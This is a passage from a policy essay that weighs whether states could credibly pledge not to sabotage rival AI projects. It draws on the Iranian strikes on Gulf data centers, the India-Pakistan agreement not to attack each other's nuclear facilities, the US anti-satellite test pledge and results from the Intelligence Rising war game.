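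These data centers were not known to be training advanced AI. The US military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military didn't disclose whether the attack affected its operations. Iran was also retaliating in a war already under way, so the strikes don't show whether a threat to bomb data centers would restrain an AI project in peacetime.

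Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to stop treating the bombing of a data center as unthinkable, and the attacks on data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain may have been a step in that direction. The attacks also weaken the case for building data centers in neutral countries as a guarantee of good behavior, since hosting another country's computers did not protect the Emirates or Bahrain.

### A promise between enemies

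In the early 1980s, Pakistan feared that India would copy the Osirak raid and bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta. India did study such an attack. Pakistan signaled that it would respond by hitting Indian nuclear sites, one of which is on the edge of Mumbai.

Prime ministers Rajiv Gandhi of India and Benazir Bhutto of Pakistan signed an agreement on December 31, 1988, that neither country would attack the other's nuclear installations. It came into force in January 1991. Each country promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in any direct or indirect action aimed at destroying or damaging such a facility. This wording is broad enough to include sabotage by agents as well as bombing. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and stores of radioactive material.

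Every January 1, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities, with the latitude and longitude of each, under an agreement not to attack them. The agreement provides for no inspections or penalties, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list in 1992. The lists therefore offer some reassurance about the sites a rival admits to having but little about secret sites, which would matter most for AI.

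The promise has lasted through several military crises. The two countries fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, came close to a much larger one in 2002, and bombed each other's territory in 2019. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is rumored to store nuclear weapons. India denied hitting the hills, and the IAEA said there had been no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The governments exchanged lists on January 1, 2026, for the 35th year in a row.

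Both countries kept building nuclear weapons after the pledge, but it is less clear whether either built faster because it no longer feared attack. They tested them in 1998 and had about 170 to 180 warheads each by early 2025. By later Indian accounts, Gandhi ordered the development of a usable weapon in 1989, a few months after signing. That order could support the view that the threat of attack had been holding India back.

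The more likely explanation is that India feared being overtaken. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment program, had told an Indian journalist in 1987 that Pakistan had the bomb. Pakistan had kept enriching uranium throughout the years when it most feared an Indian raid. By 1988 the threat of attack was doing little to restrain either program, so the promise removed little restraint. It also did nothing to end the arms race.

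The United States and China would also lack one reason that India and Pakistan had to keep their pledge. Bombing a working reactor can spread radioactive material across a region, including the attacker's own side of the border. Bombing a data center would start a fire and destroy chips, but it wouldn't spread radioactive material. A country that had promised to spare a rival's AI project might also come to believe that the rival's next model would bring permanent domination, which neither India nor Pakistan expected of the other's next reactor.

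The agreement is still good evidence that two hostile states can make a promise of this kind and keep disclosing lists of targets for decades without trusting each other. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same during a race.

### A promise made alone

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Washington asked for nothing in return, though it encouraged other countries to make the same pledge.

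More than 30 states have made the commitment. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make it, by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against. Neither is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after the American announcement, but these tests were already rare, so it is hard to attribute their restraint to the pledge.

There's no sign that the US pledge to stop certain anti-satellite tests made Russia or China develop anti-satellite weapons faster. Both were already developing them, and the pledge gave them little new to exploit. The United States had shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, and it kept the missiles. It didn't promise not to attack satellites in a war, and it remained free to use jammers and other weapons that leave no debris.

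A promise not to sabotage AI projects would give up much more than the satellite pledge. It would ban attacks themselves, not just tests, and it would matter most in an emergency. The satellite pledge is also easy to check, because radars around the world can detect the debris. Among possible AI pledges, a promise not to bomb data centers is the most similar, but a state making it would still give up a military option rather than an experiment that litters its own satellites' orbits.

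The American pledge shows that a state can make a commitment alone and then persuade others to join. Mostly friendly countries joined first, and the two rivals it most concerned stayed out. If the same happened with AI, dozens of governments that had never planned to sabotage American data centers might promise not to.

### Rehearsing the race

In Intelligence Rising, a war game about the AI race, four teams usually play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found governments in the game sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers said this concern had been rising over time.

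In the war games, teams playing companies tended to emphasize safety when they talked to governments and give it lower priority among themselves. This matters for a pledge not to sabotage rivals, because a rival that learned to discount such assurances would have trouble telling a cautious project from one that was racing ahead. Attacks on the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

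These results fit both sides of the debate. If players who fall behind do attack, the threat of sabotage is believable, as MAIM requires. But the leading teams evidently kept going until someone attacked them, so the threat had not restrained them enough. In the games MIRI's Abecassis has described, both sides often used sabotage and neither gave up.

Players also know that nobody will die if they order a missile strike, so they may attack more readily than a president would. A game that squeezes years of AI progress into one day leaves little time for quiet diplomacy. The designers must also decide in advance how well sabotage works and how much each team can see of the others, which are two of the main points in dispute.

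War games would be more useful for judging a pledge if designers ran the same scenario many times. In half the runs, teams would be bound by a public promise not to sabotage rivals, and in the rest they could threaten sabotage. Designers could then vary how much each team learns about its rival. How often the leading team cut safety work in each half would give a rough estimate of *p*(threat) and *p*(pledge), at least for the kind of people who play.
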